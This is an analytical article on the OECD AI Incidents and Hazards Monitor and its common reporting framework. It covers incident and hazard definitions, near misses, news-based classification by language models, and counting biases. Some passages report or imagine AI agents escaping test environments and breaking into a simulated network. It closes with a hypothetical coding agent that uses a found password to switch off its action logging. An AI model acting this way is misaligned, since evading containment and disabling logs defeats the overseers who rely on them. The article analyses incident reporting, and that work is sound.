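# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor and common reporting framework: can one system record both everyday AI harms and frontier near misses?

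## What the OECD counts as an AI incident, and where near misses fit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. It gathers statistics, compares policies and writes standards that governments adopt by agreement. Its members agreed a Recommendation on AI in 2019, and since then it has also tried to track what goes wrong with AI systems. It runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor), a public record of AI events built from news stories. It has also published a common reporting framework, a list of 29 fields for anyone who wants to report an AI incident.

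The OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the common reporting framework share one set of definitions, which has to cover very different events. For example, a chatbot might harm a customer, or a model might do something alarming in a test inside an AI company without anyone getting hurt. Whether a single system can record both kinds of event is an open question, and much of the answer depends on what the OECD's terms mean.

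### How the work came about

When the OECD announced the monitor in 2023, it said that AI harms were known but reported without a consistent method. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative already ran a public collection, the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors review each submission. The Collaborative joined the OECD's experts. Governments lacked a shared vocabulary, however, and several of them, above all the European Union, were already drafting their own reporting rules. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should align their reporting before those schemes start, because aligning it afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

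OECD experts began work on AI risks and incidents in 2020, and in January 2023 the organisation set up a dedicated expert group. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, the US standards agency NIST, the White House science office and a Slovenian research institute. One stream of the group's work would settle the definitions and then design a reporting framework. The other built the monitor, partly as a "reality check" on whether the definitions worked with real events.

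The monitor was running before its central terms were final. It went public as a beta version in autumn 2023, in the same week as a paper surveying how other fields define incidents. The definitions followed in May 2024 and the framework in February 2025. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reports that the definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation.

### Incidents, hazards and degrees of seriousness

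The dividing line is whether harm has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
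- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

These headings are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation go under (c), whereas financial loss and damage to a company's reputation go under (d) as harm to property. "Use" includes misuse, whether intentional or not. The definition also covers development, so an incident can happen before a product exists. For example, a company may infringe copyright by training a model on protected material. An event inside a laboratory can therefore be an AI incident if it causes harm.

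The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words as an AI incident, with the same four harms, except that the event, circumstance or series of events "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

Perset and Aranda then grade both terms by severity. A serious AI incident involves death, a serious violation of rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to either.

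| | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four harms | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Serious harm | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| A community or society may be unable to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

The weak point is the word "serious", which each jurisdiction may define for itself. This flexibility was probably necessary to reach agreement, but it means that two countries can apply the same definitions to the same event and grade it differently. Perset and Aranda also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, without specifying how many.

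### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which something went wrong and could have caused harm, but serious harm did not follow. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) retells a well-known example from aviation. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia on instruments, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same spot, but narrowly missed the mountain and landed. That airline warned its own pilots about the near miss but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

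The earlier flight offered the same lesson as the later one without any deaths, but only one company learned it. The US aviation regulator responded by asking NASA to run a shared reporting system, which opened in April 1976 and still works on the same principles. Reports are voluntary and confidential, nobody is punished for reporting, and the people who collect the reports are independent of those who enforce the rules. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month.

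Aviation regulators and the OECD use the word "incident" differently. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), a survey that informed the OECD's definitions, collects the terms used in other fields. In US aviation rules, an "incident" is an occurrence *other than* an accident that affects or could affect safety. The EU's aviation rules use "serious incident" for circumstances that indicate a high probability of an accident, in other words a bad near miss. For the OECD, a serious incident means that somebody has died or that something comparably grave has happened. If an AI system flying a plane narrowly avoided a crash, the event would therefore be an incident under aviation rules but a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

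The expert group's 2023 draft scale included near misses as a separate step. Its four steps were hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. A near miss was an event in which an AI system almost caused harm and only circumstance, rather than any safety measure, prevented it. The stocktaking paper uses self-driving cars as an example. A car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at an intersection, that is a near miss if it hits nothing and an incident if it causes identifiable harm.

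The experts later dropped the separate step and classified near misses as hazards, reasoning that nobody could determine objectively when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. In May 2024, Perset and Aranda explained in a one-line note to the definition of a hazard that near misses count as hazards because they could have led to an AI incident.

The next note adds "AI-related risks", to the extent that they could lead to incidents. This makes "hazard" much broader than "near miss". It covers both the car that ran the intersection and the defective car still in the showroom. It can also include a warning that cars of this type will one day cause crashes, even if nothing has happened to any particular car. The monitor covered this broader range from the start. Its 2023 version had a checkbox for "future threats only", which the OECD described as a way to see only forward-looking news.

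The experts' reason, that closeness is hard to judge, is a sound argument against rating near misses by how close they came to harm, but a much weaker one against simply recording that an event happened and caused no harm. Two honest people can disagree about closeness because it is a judgement about something that did not happen. But they can separate an event from a warning without measuring closeness, for example by checking whether the car went through the intersection.

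The stocktaking paper also describes an alternative taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which grades near misses by the harm they nearly caused. An event that almost killed many people gets the top grade, "critical", as does an event that did kill many. The grade therefore reflects how severe the harm could have been, although a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell whether anyone died.

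Folding near misses into hazards also had the advantage of covering events that a safety measure stopped. Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, such as running commands on a computer) tries to leave its test environment, and monitoring software blocks it. Under the 2023 wording this was not a near miss, because a safety measure worked. It fits the 2024 definition of a hazard, provided that harm could plausibly have followed. The boundary between hazards and incidents is less clear. If the agent does get out and reads another company's files, its developer may call that a near miss, but it is an AI incident if the access broke a law protecting somebody's rights.

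### Harms in public view and near misses inside companies

For a public record, who can know about an event matters even more than its label. Some AI harms hurt someone who has a reason to complain and can go to a court or a newspaper. The harm may still go unnoticed (a rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision), but at least someone outside the company has a stake in finding out.

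An internal near miss happens inside an AI developer, or inside a contractor that tests models for one, and it has no such person. The evidence is in the company's logs, and outsiders learn of the event only if somebody discloses it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, matter most here because a new model's behaviour may first appear in their own tests.

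OECD advisers anticipated part of this problem at workshops in 2022. Perset and colleagues record that participants expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI rather than from industry, and concluded that whistleblowing channels would be needed. They also feared that mandatory reporting would discourage companies from reporting on themselves, and so might capture near misses less well. That fear is reasonable, and aviation's voluntary, confidential reporting system lends it some support. But a voluntary scheme for AI would depend on a handful of competing companies reporting their own problems, whereas NASA receives reports from thousands of individual pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and controllers.

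*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and lists seven ways in which such systems differ, including who submits the reports and whether the risk has already turned into harm. Public harms and internal near misses differ in both respects, so a system that suits one may not suit the other.

Many events may start out inside companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a story for the news site Axios, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers, were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. "Security incident" is a broad term, so the figure is not a count of near misses in the sense above, but nobody could assemble it from news coverage of separate events.

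Some internal events do become public. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, December 2026) links to an entry in the monitor about AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had escaped their testing environments. The monitor can evidently record such a case once it has been reported in the news.

### Three tests: detection, description and counting

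A useful record must do more than include an event, and a system can do well on one requirement and badly on another. It therefore helps to apply three separate tests to each event.

An event must be detected to get into the record, and AIM finds events in news coverage. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the OECD chose the media as a starting point because many other incidents are never disclosed publicly, and it expects the reported ones to be only a small subset. A public harm is detected if a journalist writes about it, but an internal near miss must be disclosed before a journalist can cover it. The OECD has planned since 2023 to let people submit reports directly, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists that process as still in development.

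The framework describes an event adequately if its 29 fields can record the facts someone would need in order to learn from it. Those facts vary with the kind of event. For a wrongful arrest, they include who was harmed, how badly, and what part the software played. After a near miss, the most valuable fact is often what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again.

Counting requires entries that can be added up and compared across years or kinds of system. Each entry has to represent one event, and the threshold for inclusion has to stay the same. Calculating a rate also requires some measure of exposure, meaning how much people use a system and so how many chances it has to do harm. Ten incidents among a thousand users is a much higher rate than ten among a billion.

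Media coverage of AI incidents can easily be mistaken for a measure of the incidents themselves. On the monitor's front page, the OECD calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor" and says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both observations are about news coverage, and neither gives the number of people harmed or the number harmed per user. A later OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, also measures coverage, sorting the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share.

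Hazards are harder to count than incidents because the category includes both things that happened and things that people fear. A warning and an agent that got out of its test environment can each count as one entry. Even if every entry described real events, the number of entries would not give the number of events, because the entry that Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé linked to covers agents from four companies.

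## How the monitor turns news stories into records

AIM builds its entries automatically. A news company supplies the articles, OpenAI language models sort and describe them, and the OECD's published steps do not include human review before an entry appears. The number of entries and what each one represents therefore depend on a series of fairly small design choices.

### From articles to labels

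The articles come from Event Registry, a news intelligence platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles that cover the same happening, calls each group an event, and tags it with the concepts that come up in it. According to the OECD's methodology page, AIM retrieves only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition.

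The word "event" is slightly misleading because it means a group of articles. If a self-driving car hits somebody and forty newspapers report it, the forty articles should form one event. But a speech about the future of work can also be an event if several newspapers cover it. If coverage of a faulty benefits system refers only to "the computer", the story may never get an AI tag, and AIM will then miss it at the first step.

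Since November 2024, language models have sorted the retrieved events into AI incidents, AI hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's definitions. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, first removes events that seem unrelated based on their summaries, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. This saves money because most AI news has nothing to do with harm and the small model is cheap to run. The larger model can still reject an unrelated event that the small model let through, such as a product launch, but it can't recover a real incident that the small model discarded.

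The same two models then classify each article in the event, this time from its text. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event as an incident based on its summary, then classify two of its three articles as describing a hazard, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of the three had been classified as an incident or a hazard, the event would have been labelled "unrelated" and dropped from the monitor.

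Going back to the articles is a sensible check, because a summary can easily lose the detail that matters. Counting them is cruder, because the majority can miss the harm. If a local reporter finds someone injured by a faulty device while two outlets further away write only about the risk, the record will show a hazard, even though harm has happened and the event is an incident under the OECD's definition. Several outlets that print the same agency story could also outnumber a better-informed one.

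Some published labels seem inconsistent with the definitions. AIM prints a machine-written explanation of the label under each entry. In February 2026, its front page included Ford's recall of about 4.4 million vehicles over a software fault that could disable trailer lights and brakes. The recall was labeled an incident, with an explanation citing "a safety risk and potential harm", but no injury or damage was reported, so it looks much more like a hazard. Another front-page entry, from November, was labeled a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred, although its summary describes AI-assisted cyberattacks in Hyderabad "resulting in significant financial fraud". One model writes the summary and others choose the label, using partly different text, so the two may not match.

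These are individual examples, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate. But they fall on the boundary between incident and hazard, as near misses do.

The methodology page gives no accuracy scores for the language models, but the OECD published scores for the system that AIM used before November 2024. That system was a classifier that Event Registry trained on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 similar-looking examples that were not AI incidents. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, an archived note on the system, reports that 89% of the examples the classifier flagged in a test were AI incidents (its precision) and that it found 90% of the incidents in the test (its recall). It was worse at describing incidents, with a precision of 76% for the level of harm and 57% for the type of harm.

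Scores like these can look better in a test than in daily use, because incidents are rare in the news. The OECD says that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and ends up with around 10 incidents or hazards. If 990 of the 1,000 were irrelevant and the models wrongly accepted 1% of those, they would add about 10 false entries a day, as many as there were real ones. The actual rate may be far lower, since the second model and the check on individual articles should both help, but the models need to be extremely accurate to keep false entries rare when 99% of events are irrelevant.

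The published description may also be out of date. The front page's explanations mention "Complementary Information", apparently a category for updates and responses to earlier events, and by November 2026 they also mentioned "Beneficial Use". The methodology page has neither category. It names models dating from between May 2024 and January 2025, which the OECD may since have replaced.

### Writing the entry and merging duplicates

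Once an event has passed the filters, a third model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title, summary and descriptive details, including the type of harm, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet. AIM picks the articles according to how highly the outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD chose this method to balance the popularity of outlets against fair geographical representation.

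Users can then filter the entries. The front page that the OECD published in September 2026 has filters for nine harm types, from death to reputational damage, and for industry, business function, the AI system's task and its degree of autonomy. It has no filter for the OECD's grades of severity, so users can select deaths as a harm type but cannot search directly for serious incidents, serious hazards or AI disasters. In February 2026, entries had a "severity" field, but it contained only "AI incident" or "AI hazard", and by November the field had been removed.

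Automatic description can produce errors that a human editor would notice at once. In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovenian conference paper of October 2024 by developers of the monitor, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues report that they got two results when they filtered the older version for events in Slovenia. One was about the growth in Microsoft's carbon emissions, and its only visible link to Slovenia was a remark in an article that the company had used more electricity than the country did. A modern language model would probably avoid that mistake.

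The last step is to merge entries about the same thing. AIM converts each new summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the embeddings of existing summaries. The comparison uses cosine similarity. If **a** and **b** are two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions, their similarity is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

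where θ is the angle between the arrows. Two texts with much the same meaning should point in nearly the same direction and score close to 1. AIM picks out the ten existing summaries with the highest scores, and o3-mini then assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

This procedure can merge too much or too little, and an example from 1 December 2026 seems to show both failures. That day, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* combined two separate events in one entry: a UK test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network, and AI-powered attacks that disrupted government services in Canada. Another entry appeared to cover the same Canadian attacks. The explanation for the combined entry treats the simulated break-in as harm that really occurred, so the monitor recorded a test without a victim as an AI incident.

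### The four-day window

AIM runs once a day and processes events one to four days old. The delay gives newspapers time to report a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. For four days after an event, AIM adds new articles to the existing entry. The OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

Suppose a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice on 1 June. Articles published by 5 June go into one entry. The family sues in September, a regulator publishes its findings the following spring, and a newspaper runs a long investigation a year after that. Each of these produces a new cluster of articles, and AIM has to determine whether it describes a new incident. The merging step should match some of these clusters to the original entry. But a summary of the lawsuit will mostly cover the defendant, the court and the damages sought, so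 it may not look much like the summary from June.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) expect this to have a real effect on AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years later. They add that the filters let through composite narratives (stories about a trend or many events), and AIM then records each one as if it were a single incident.

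Late coverage also affects the dates. An entry dated 9 November 2026 concerns pupils in South Korea who cheated in exams with AI smart glasses, but according to its summary, the four cases happened in 2023. Another, dated a day later, is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator and goes back to a breach in June. A chart of AIM entries by month therefore shows when newspapers wrote about events, which can be long after they happened.

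The second consequence is that an entry's summary and other details reflect the first few articles, because AIM currently writes them when it adds the entry. This matters more for events that come to light slowly. The first reports of a car crash may be enough, since they usually give the place, the vehicle and the injuries. When a company discloses that one of its models misbehaved, the early coverage may contain little more than the company's own statement. Later articles might establish what the model did or why the safeguards failed, but those published within the four days would join the first entry without changing its summary, and the rest would go into another entry.

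### How many entries there are

On the same page, the OECD says that AIM records around 10 incidents or hazards a day and that it records an average of 30, without explaining the difference. The first figure agrees with the OECD's 2025 average of 324 entries a month, or just under 11 a day. The second is close to the pace in late 2026, when the total on the front page rose by 598 between 10 November and 1 December, or about 28 a day.

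| Date | Incidents and hazards in AIM |
|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 12,883 |
| 27 February 2026 | 13,664 |
| Spring 2026 | 14,530 |
| 10 November 2026 | 18,935 |
| 1 December 2026 | 19,533 |

The August 2024 figure comes from Grobelnik and colleagues, who report that the entries drew on 70,612 articles. Mengesha and colleagues recorded the total for spring 2026, and the other figures are from AIM's front page.

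The first two rows of the table seem inconsistent. The total rose by only 781 in the eighteen months between them, but 324 entries a month in 2025 would have added almost 3,900 in that year alone. The most likely explanation is that the OECD has been revising older entries. It says it is reclassifying everything from before November 2024 with the new method. For the totals to be consistent, that work must have removed or merged more than 3,000 of the 12,883 old entries, or about a quarter.

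The reclassification changed the record substantially, although the underlying events were the same. It may well be an improvement, because the old classifier used a looser definition, under which an unexpected event could count if an AI system merely deviated from its expected performance. But anyone who downloaded the data in 2024 and again in 2026 would have two quite different records of the same years. The daily rates above are also approximate, since reclassification can change the total without any new events.

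The total for spring 2026 was 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so about 37% were hazards. AIM does not distinguish near misses from other hazards. The twenty most recent entries on the front page of 1 December give some idea of how many there are, although they are a tiny sample from two days. Twelve are incidents and eight are hazards, and none of the eight is a near miss like the airliner that only just cleared the mountain. The hazards include a forecast that AI could make asset prices collapse, warnings from financial authorities in Denmark and the UK, a stress test of credit ratings, Chinese export controls on robots, a plan to put a data centre in orbit, and a rumour that somebody had broken a common form of encryption. The eighth, about fake content targeting Bangladesh's army, describes something that was happening at the time.

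If that sample is at all typical, the hazard count is a very poor measure of how often AI systems almost cause harm. It mostly reflects frequent warnings about AI from public figures and institutions.

### The OECD's trends paper

The OECD's February 2026 trends paper finds three broad patterns among its 14 themes: increasing, intermittent and declining shares of the coverage.

The average number of recorded incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. The share involving autonomous vehicles fell from nearly 18% to under 8%. Synthetic media, which covers deepfakes and other generated content, accounts for more than 14%.

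When the total is growing this fast, a topic's share can fall even as its number of entries rises. If the two figures for autonomous vehicles belong to 2022 and 2025, they went from 18% of 92 entries a month, or about 17, to 8% of 324, or about 26. Coverage of self-driving cars would then have increased by roughly half while its share more than halved, and a transport regulator would be mistaken to read "declining" as "less of a problem". The OECD is careful to say that certain themes receive *comparatively* less coverage.

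The rise from 92 to 324 came with a slight fall in incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, which suggests that harm stories have grown along with AI news in general. But the share is calculated from a count of news events, which has no fixed relationship to how much people use AI. A year with many stories about product launches, share prices and elections could lower the share even if every system became more dangerous.

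The change of method in November 2024 further complicates the comparison between 2022 and 2025. Reclassifying the older entries should make the two years comparable, but until that work is complete, some of the growth could come from the change of method.

The themes the OECD highlights in presenting the paper are synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. None of these is about loss of control (an AI system acting outside its operators' control) or behaviour in laboratory tests. The nearest theme is cyberattacks, which could plausibly group a story about an agent that broke out of its test environment with stories about criminals who use AI to steal passwords. These incidents have very different causes and call for different remedies. The paper came out before most of the containment failures of 2026, so a later edition might group stories differently.

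### What news coverage leaves out

The subset of incidents and hazards that reaches AIM would be easier to use if it were a random sample, but it isn't.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part and make a record that survives. That record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions.

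Losses compound across the six filters. An event with an 80% chance of passing each filter would have a 26% chance of passing all six (0.8⁶). At 50% for each, the chance falls below 2%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how moderate differences at each stage could make one kind of harm appear in a database more than ten times as often as another that is equally common.

The events most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected with AI, and they have an identifiable victim who speaks English and has the resources to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company has to comment. Cases of algorithmic bias that people take to court have a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises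 people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

AIM is less dominated by English-speaking countries than this might suggest. Eight of the twenty entries on the December front page are from the United States, but others come from Egypt, South Korea, Bangladesh, Romania and Denmark. Choosing outlets by their rank within each country may improve how AIM describes an event, but it can't help with events that no outlet covered.

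An internal near miss may easily pass the first filters, because the test was run to see what the AI would do, but then go unreported because the company doesn't disclose it. If the company does publish it, news coverage becomes much more likely, because the story is new, dramatic and about a famous company.

However, news coverage may shrink as incidents become familiar. The first AI agent to escape from a test is international news, but later escapes may get only brief mentions in trade newsletters. If journalists lose interest faster than the problem grows, AIM could show fewer near misses in a year when more occurred. Editors' choices affect the data on every topic in this way, and the AI Incident Database has made a preliminary study of how journalists' and readers' interests affect its own news-based collection.

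For these reasons a raw count mixes up three things, which Mengesha and colleagues separate. In simplified form,

number of entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm gets recorded.

Monthly entries rose from 92 to 324, a factor of about 3.5. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2022, and a given harm was 17% more likely to be recorded, those two changes would account for the whole increase, with no change in how dangerous AI systems were per use. Other values for use and recording would imply that the systems had become safer or more dangerous. AIM provides only the number of entries, so it can't show which of these happened.

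Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless argue that such databases probably give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if they count some incidents twice, because so much AI harm goes unreported. This seems right for incidents but doesn't carry over to hazards. The number of near misses could be well below the number of entries if most of those entries are warnings and forecasts, or far above it if companies don't disclose most of their near misses.

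The OECD does not independently verify the articles AIM uses and cannot guarantee that the information is accurate or complete. It says that including a story does not mean endorsing it, and the front page adds that nobody should report AIM's contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. In 2024, Grobelnik and colleagues suggested that the developers could check whether reported incidents were true by combining independent sources, running software that detects fake news and reviewing entries by hand. The published steps draw on several outlets to describe an event but do not include checking whether the story is true.

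### Submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions

The OECD has announced three further sources for AIM: court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities, and an open submission process through which people could file reports using the common reporting framework. All three would help with the weaknesses above. A court ruling includes findings of fact, and a regulator may have powers to demand documents that journalists could not obtain.

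None of the three appears to be in operation. The OECD's methodology page still lists them all as planned, in the same words as an earlier copy. In December 2026 the front page still named Event Registry as its data source.

Legal cases enter AIM as news stories. In February 2026, for example, AIM recorded a Rome Labour Court ruling that a graphic designer's dismissal after the employer adopted AI tools was lawful. AIM still labelled the case an AI incident, and the explanation classed the dismissal as a harm to labour rights. Losing a job is arguably harmful whatever a court decides. But if AIM took in rulings directly, someone would have to decide whether a finding that no law was broken should change the label, and the current method has no step for that.

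Open submission would be the biggest of the three changes because only it would let people with first-hand knowledge record an event before a newspaper, court or regulator has taken it up. An engineer who had watched a model bypass its safeguards could describe what happened, as could a customer whose complaint was too small to interest a journalist.

The AI Incident Database has accepted submissions for years, and its experience suggests that a form alone does not bring in many events the news has missed. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors had come across a story and passed it on. Human editors identified 1,460 incidents from this material, compared with AIM's 9,218. The editing leaves fewer duplicates, but most of the events had already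 been in the news. To record other events, AIM would need reports from people inside the companies, who would want to know what protection they had before they filled in a form.

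## The 29 fields of the common reporting framework

The OECD drew up the common reporting framework for insiders and anyone else with something to report. Each report is a completed set of the framework's 29 fields, which the OECD calls criteria. The framework accepts reports of hazards, which include near misses. But a report may not be able to convey what matters about a near miss, because the OECD took the fields from older lists made for other purposes.

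### From 88 candidates to 29

Perset and colleagues drew their candidates from four sources:

- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, a list of 37 features that policymakers can use to describe a system;
- the AI Incident Database, which has two taxonomies of 70 and 18 fields;
- the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which collects recall notices from 47 jurisdictions and describes each one in 16 fields;
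- AIM, which had 27 fields at the time.

That makes 168 fields. Perset and colleagues count 88 candidate fields, presumably because many of the 168 overlap. They give the number under each topic but don't list the candidates, so readers can't tell which ones the OECD rejected.

The framework includes all ten candidate fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country, the sector and the groups affected. The OECD then added 19 "complementary" fields for essential details that the first ten missed, such as who is submitting the report, how much harm there was, and whether the training data played a part. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD article introducing the framework, says the selection was based on relevance, frequency and feedback from policymakers and AI experts.

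Starting a common format with the fields that most sources share is sensible, since existing databases can then convert their entries easily, but it favours whatever people were already recording. A feature of AI systems that had only recently begun to matter was unlikely to be in three older lists, and could be included only if the OECD chose it as one of the 19. About two thirds of the framework therefore depends on a judgement that Perset and colleagues explain only in general terms.

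### The eight dimensions

The OECD sorts the fields into eight dimensions. Five come from the 2022 classification framework, and the other three cover the report itself, the harm and any further information.

| Dimension | Candidates | Fields chosen | What the chosen fields cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the event; submitter; date; country; supporting material; system name and version; developer or deployer |
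| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity; type of harm; amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Groups affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD AI principles |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Any link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Any link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
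| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task; maximum level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the event; anything else |

The technical dimensions were cut the most. Data and input, AI model, and task and output had 30 candidates between them, and the framework kept only six.

There was a good reason to keep the technical part short. When the OECD (2022) tested its classification framework in a public survey, 151 people each gave a complete description of one of seven example systems, such as a credit-scoring program or a voice assistant. They agreed much more often about the people a system affected and its economic setting than about its technical features, and they left many of the technical questions blank or gave uncertain answers. A form for the general public would probably have the same problem. An engineer at the company that built the system could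 answer far more technical questions, but would fill in the same 29 fields.

The format of the answers also affects what a researcher can do with them. Some fields are free text, and others have a list of options, usually ending in "other". Six are checkboxes: wrongful use, human rights, critical infrastructure, training data, the model, and the interaction of several systems. A checkbox is quick to fill in, but an empty one could mean "no" or "I don't know". If a customer reports a chatbot's bad advice and leaves the training data box empty, the empty box is not evidence that the training data was fine. A researcher who calculated the share of incidents linked to training data would probably get too low a figure, especially if most reports came from outsiders.

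### Seven mandatory fields

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. The other 22 are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it.

A report can therefore be complete by the OECD's standard without stating when or where something happened, or which AI system was involved. This is because Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to submit a report, and say that a short list of mandatory fields streamlines the process. A job applicant who suspects that software rejected them may not know who made it. If the form required the developer's name, many people with genuine complaints would give up or guess.

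Blank fields mostly make incidents harder to count. If two people report the same car crash and neither gives the date, the place or the model of the car, whoever runs the database has to spot the duplicate from the descriptions alone. A table of incidents by developer would leave out every report with the developer field blank, and the gaps would not be random, because a victim is less likely than an employee to know who built the system.

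Dates could be mandatory without excluding reporters who don't know them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the option of having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same approach would work for the system and its developer. An "unknown" is more useful than a blank because it shows that the reporter considered the question.

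AIM's entries give some idea of how often optional fields can be left blank. The OECD has begun using AIM to tag news stories with the framework's fields. Among the twenty most recent entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in early December 2026, nine had a task, two had a business function and one had a level of autonomy. That one was about Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. An entry about AI agents that had escaped from test environments had no level of autonomy, although how independently the agents were acting is central to the story. People with direct knowledge of an incident might do better than AIM's language models at filling in these fields.

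### Six links between an AI system and an incident

The mandatory field on how the system relates to the event comes closest to recording a cause. Perset and colleagues list six links, three direct and three indirect, with examples of each.

| Link | Meaning | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
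| Contributing factor | The system plays a secondary part | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The system misses something it was supposed to handle | A fraud detector doesn't flag suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Someone trusts the system too much, or deliberately misuses it | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggestion; someone uses a security system's facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
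| Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data; a driver stops a car from changing lanes to avoid a collision |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates data protection rules |

Reporters can choose several links, explain each choice and add their own. The OECD says the list is not exhaustive. Being able to choose several links is useful because accidents often have several causes. If a hospital's software suggests the wrong drug and a tired doctor approves it, both the first and the fourth link apply.

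The fourth link, however, oddly combines problems that need different remedies. A doctor who trusts a machine too much needs training or a better on-screen warning, while someone who secretly tracks people may need to be prosecuted. A regulator who counted the reports under this heading would have to read the explanations to find out which problem was growing. "Human error" has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it groups the people who build a system with those who use it.

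Reporting schemes differ in how they record causes. Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD's fields with the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents and with a proposal from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Commission's template has open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a later report. The OECD and CSET try to sort causes into categories from the start. Categories are easier to count, but a reporter may have to choose one before anyone has investigated.

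### Filling in the fields for an internal near miss

Suppose a frontier developer is testing a coding agent before release. The agent finds a password left in a file, uses it to turn off the program that logs its actions, and carries on with its task. Two hours later an engineer notices the gap in the log and stops the test. Nobody outside the company is harmed, and the engineer decides to report the event using the OECD's fields.

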